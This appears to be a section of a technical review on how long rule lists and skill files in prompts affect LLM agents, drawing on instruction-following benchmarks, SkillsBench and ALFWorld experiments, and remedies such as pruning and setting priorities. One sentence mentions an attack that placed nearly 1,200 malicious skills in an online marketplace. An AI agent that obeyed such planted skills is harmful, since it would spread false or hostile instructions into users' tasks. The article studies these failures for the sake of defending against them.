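Added text can also make an agent fail a task that it would otherwise complete. The term h in the formula gain ≈ m · u − h represents this harm. True rules can cause it if there are too many of them or if one leads the agent away from its goal. False rules are worse because the agent fails by obeying them.

### How compliance falls as the list grows

If a model follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all k rules with probability pᵏ. A model that follows each rule 98% of the time therefore follows all twenty of twenty rules about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and all eighty of eighty rules about 20% of the time.

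Treating rules as independent is only an approximation, and some rules are harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given a single instruction, always obeyed a ban on commas but followed a rule about specific character counts only 62% of the time. If a model always followed nineteen rules and followed a twentieth 62% of the time, its average compliance per rule would be 98%, but it would follow all twenty only 62% of the time.

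One mistake can also break several rules at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had 15 models write short texts under 1 to 12 rules, and a program checked each rule. Most pairs of rules failed nearly independently, but a text with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule that depended on the sentence count.

With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The formula gives a much lower figure for all eight, less than 0.1% (0.41⁸), mainly because the 41% is an average over very different models and rules. If half the models followed each rule 80% of the time and the other half never did, the average would be 40%, but about 8% of the texts would follow all eight. With seven or more rules, even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed all of them less than half the time.

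Models also follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 5, and the last two columns show the values the formula gives for those results.

| Rules | Essays that kept every rule | Implied rate per rule | Expected if the rate had stayed at 99.4% |
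|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 99.4% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 98.6% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 96.5% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | – | 60% |

The other four models also scored 2% or less with eighty rules. Changing the format of the list made little difference to this drop. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

### Why some models can handle thousands of instructions

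Other tests seem to show far greater capacity. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the 500 words, and the models tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026, in which newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when given 5,000.

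These results measure the share of instructions a model follows, whereas Eliav counted only perfect essays and would not count a report that omitted 50 of 5,000 required words. Including a word is also unusually easy, because the model can do it once and move on. In Vasileva's tests, models included required words 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 80% of the time on average across rule lists of all lengths. For writing an exact number of sentences, the corresponding rates were 100% and 54%. A precondition such as "be at the fridge before opening it" is more like the sentence count, since the agent has to keep track of its location.

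Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to remove such differences by using only rules that replace one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 of these rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about half as many when every word needed replacing. The number of rules a model can follow therefore also depends on how often it has to apply them.

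An agent's rules differ from essay rules because most of them apply only at certain steps. If rule i applies nᵢ times in a run and the agent keeps it with probability pᵢ each time, the chance of a run without violations is

P = Πᵢ pᵢ^(nᵢ)

again assuming independence. With three relevant rules at each of ten steps, all kept 98% of the time, the chance is about 55% (0.98³⁰). A long manual of rarely relevant rules may therefore do less harm than the essay tests suggest. But irrelevant rules could still lower each pᵢ by making the relevant one harder to find.

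Following a rule can also make a model worse at its task. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment in which requiring answers in a particular form cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. An agent might likewise choose worse actions even when it formats them perfectly.

### Do longer skill files do harm?

SkillsBench groups its tasks by the length and number of the skill files supplied with them. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the benchmark's first version, in which exhaustive skills lowered scores. Li and colleagues report that exhaustive skills had almost no effect in the current version. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

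| Skills supplied | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | +18.8 | +14.5 |
| Comprehensive | −2.9 | +0.7 |
| Two or three skills | +18.6 | +19.0 |
| Four or more skills | +5.9 | +10.1 |

The current version also reports gains of 19.0 points for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. The two versions are not directly comparable, because the developers replaced some tasks and changed the instructions, skills or environments of others, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains. But the results of both suggest that short, focused files work better.

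Neither version shows that length caused the difference, because the short and long skills belonged to different tasks. A task that needs four skills may be harder to help with. A better test would give agents the same task with a long file and a shortened one.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJuror*, ran a related test that changed how a skill was organised but kept its content the same. One version put everything in a single file. The other had a short main file that pointed to supporting files, which the agent could open when needed. Over 410 attempts with each version, the second produced 17 more successes, a gain of 4.1 points that could easily be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer. Agents used an average of 3.85 of the skill's files per attempt with the second version, compared with 1.18 with the first. The short main file helped less when success depended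 on exact output formats or numerical thresholds, perhaps because an agent that doesn't open the right supporting file misses such details.

### True rules that lead the agent astray

A rule can be sound for most tasks and unhelpful for others. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of RPMS, rules alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall success rate but lowered it from 55.6% to 33.3% on ALFWorld's "Look" tasks, which require examining an object under a lamp. That drop was from ten successes to six out of 18 tasks, so it could be due to chance. Even if the agent with rules solved none of the tasks that the agent without rules failed, chance alone would produce a four-to-none split, in one direction or the other, 12.5% of the time.

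Yuan and colleagues don't explain this drop, but two rules in their manual are possible causes. One universal rule is to finish placing a held object before searching for another. This makes sense when the goal is to put something somewhere, but in a lamp task the agent must keep holding the object while it looks for the lamp. Another rule is that the agent examines the object, not the light source. An agent that took this literally might try to "examine" the object instead of switching on the lamp, even though the prompt's list of commands has no "examine" action.

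The full system complicates this explanation because it had the same rules and still completed 12 lamp tasks. The agent may have learned how to apply the rules from its episodic memory, although that memory hurt performance on these tasks when used alone. With so few tasks, much of the pattern could be due to chance.

Rules also cut the number of time-outs from 86 to 27, but 39 runs ended with a wrong result instead. The full system had 36 such runs and memory alone had none, so this failure appeared only when the prompt contained rules. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent commits to an answer sooner, and sometimes wrongly.

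The step counts don't support that interpretation. The rules-only agent averaged 14.7 steps in its 68 successful runs and 32.1 steps over all 134 tasks, so its failures must have averaged about 50 steps, the limit. Either the calculation counted every failure as 50 steps, or the 39 wrong endings came near the end of the run. Either way, average steps fell from 37.3 without rules to 32.1 with them because the agent completed more tasks, not because it failed faster.

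The full system completed three fewer of the 21 cooling tasks than rules alone (47.6% instead of 61.9%). A difference this small may be due to chance, but Yuan and colleagues' explanation, that the rules and memories conflict, is plausible. They also acknowledge that the program accepts or deletes each memory as a whole. If a memory contains both the place where an agent found a mug and incorrect advice to cool it in the fridge, deleting the advice also deletes the location.

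On SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with skills than without. Li and colleagues found three patterns in these runs: the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen itself, or directed the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. In one of the two worst cases, an exam-scheduling task, the skill prescribed a demanding integer-programming method. Li and colleagues suggest that each skill should state the resources it is likely to use, the situations it suits and a simpler method to fall back on.

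The size of the harm is uncertain here too. Each task had 54 attempts with skills and 54 without (18 configurations, three attempts each), so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is a difference of four attempts. Some of the 13 tasks would probably have shown a small drop even if the skills had no effect. In the first version, Jiang and colleagues report a drop of 39.3 points on the worst task, which is harder to attribute to chance.

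### How one false rule spreads

When a rule is false, better compliance increases the damage. A model that follows a false rule 98% of the time makes the same mistake on almost every task to which the rule applies, whereas missing a true rule 2% of the time causes only occasional mistakes. Yuan and colleagues warn that their rules-first policy would spread an error in a rule throughout the system.

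Suppose the RPMS manual contained *KnowAgent*'s mistaken rule that food must be in the microwave before the agent heats it. The error would spread like this:

1. The agent opens the microwave and puts the apple inside. The environment accepts both actions, so nothing seems wrong.
2. The agent tries to heat the apple, and the environment returns "Nothing happens". By another rule in the manual, this means that a precondition was not met.
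3. The agent checks the precondition it has been given. The apple is in the microwave, so the false rule seems to be satisfied, and the agent looks for the problem elsewhere.
4. Rules-first arbitration may delete any memory of an agent heating food while holding it, although such a record could correct the mistake.

A false rule could also affect the memory store, because Yuan and colleagues filled it by running an agent with the rules in its prompt. If a rule about heating were false, those practice runs would produce few successful examples of heating. The test set has 23 heating tasks, so one false rule could put about 17% of the benchmark at risk while leaving the other tasks unaffected. A developer who looked only at the overall success rate might not notice the problem.

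A rule can also become false when someone updates the software or moves the manual to another environment, such as from ALFWorld's visual simulator to its text version. Text retrieved from untrusted sources can contain false rules too. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one online marketplace.

The experiments that put deliberate errors in ACE's lessons and in Zhang, Kweon and Han's task records are only a rough guide to this kind of harm. ACE tolerated some harmful lessons, but it could revise them from feedback, whereas a fixed manual stays wrong until someone edits it. In Zhang, Kweon and Han's project tests, a gate used the corrupted record to decide which actions to refuse, so the drop in success reflects the effect of enforcing an error more than the effect of reading one.

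### When two rules conflict

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that when a skill has more than twenty rules, the rules compete for the model's attention, and the model resolves conflicts between them by random sampling instead of by priority. They infer this from how models work and do not measure it. Vasileva's experiments suggest that the model's choice between conflicting rules is less random than they claim.

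One researcher wrote 444 prompts containing rules that no text could satisfy at the same time. For example, one prompt prohibited the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". In this type of conflict, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a rule about the sum of the numbers in the text, they kept the ban 91% of the time and never met the other rule. All 15 models showed the same preferences.

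If a model consistently favors one rule over another, that doesn't help a developer much when the favored rule is the less important one. For example, a model might obey a concrete instruction to complete a booking and break a more general rule about when bookings are allowed. Results from essay rules may not predict what an agent would do with booking rules, but they are a reason not to let the model choose which rule to follow.

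The RPMS manual's inconsistent advice about where to search first is a milder conflict, and it may have led the agent to try the fridge in the apple run. Rules-first arbitration couldn't have resolved it, because it compares memories with rules, not rules with one another.

### Which remedy suits which problem

The simplest remedy for a list that is too long is to delete some rules. On Eliav's figures for Claude Sonnet 5, cutting a list of forty rules to twenty would raise the share of perfect essays from 24% to 75%. However, an agent may fail every time it needs a rule that was deleted, so pruning helps only if the deleted rules contribute little. Good candidates for deletion are facts that the model already knows and rules that the environment enforces with a clear error message.

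Loading rules by task keeps the full manual but shows the agent only the part selected for its task. Showing the rule about finishing a placement only in tasks that involve placing something could prevent the suspected problem with the lamp tasks. RPMS already selects its domain rules in this way, but its universal rules go into every prompt. Making a rule universal therefore requires more evidence than adding it for one type of task. Loading by task also creates a new risk that the agent or program will fail to load a rule it needs.

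Repeating rules may help when an agent loses track of them during a long run. In a test of long conversations that Kutomanov describes, repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised the share of requirements that models met by 22.3 percentage points. Asking a model to plan before writing didn't help in Vasileva's tests. Giving a model five attempts and counting only the best raised the number of rules it could handle by one or two, but an agent that has already changed a customer's booking may not get another attempt.

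Explicit priorities address conflicts between true rules. For example, a manual could state that company policy comes before speed, or that a rule for lamp tasks overrides the universal rule about placing objects. But a false rule does more harm if it ranks highly. For rules about how actions work, it would be safer to let repeated observations override the manual. If heating keeps failing while the apple is in the microwave, the agent would then try it with the apple in hand. Observations shouldn't override company policy, because an action can succeed in the environment even if the company forbids it.

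Removing a rule and testing the agent again can show whether the rule helps, but the effect of one rule is usually small. Suppose removing a rule changes the overall success rate by three percentage points and changes the result on one task in five. A paired test would need about 1,700 tasks to detect this reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level), while ALFWorld's usual test set has 134. Testing only on tasks where the rule applies makes its effect easier to detect. Removing one rule at a time can also make a useful rule look unnecessary if another rule contains the same information, because the agent can still rely on the other rule.

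Developers can check a rule about what an action requires without comparing results over many tasks. For example, to test whether an agent must be holding an apple to heat it, a developer can try the heat command with the apple in the microwave, then repeat it with the apple in hand. Search advice and other procedures need comparisons over many tasks. For company policies, developers should compare violation rates instead of success rates.
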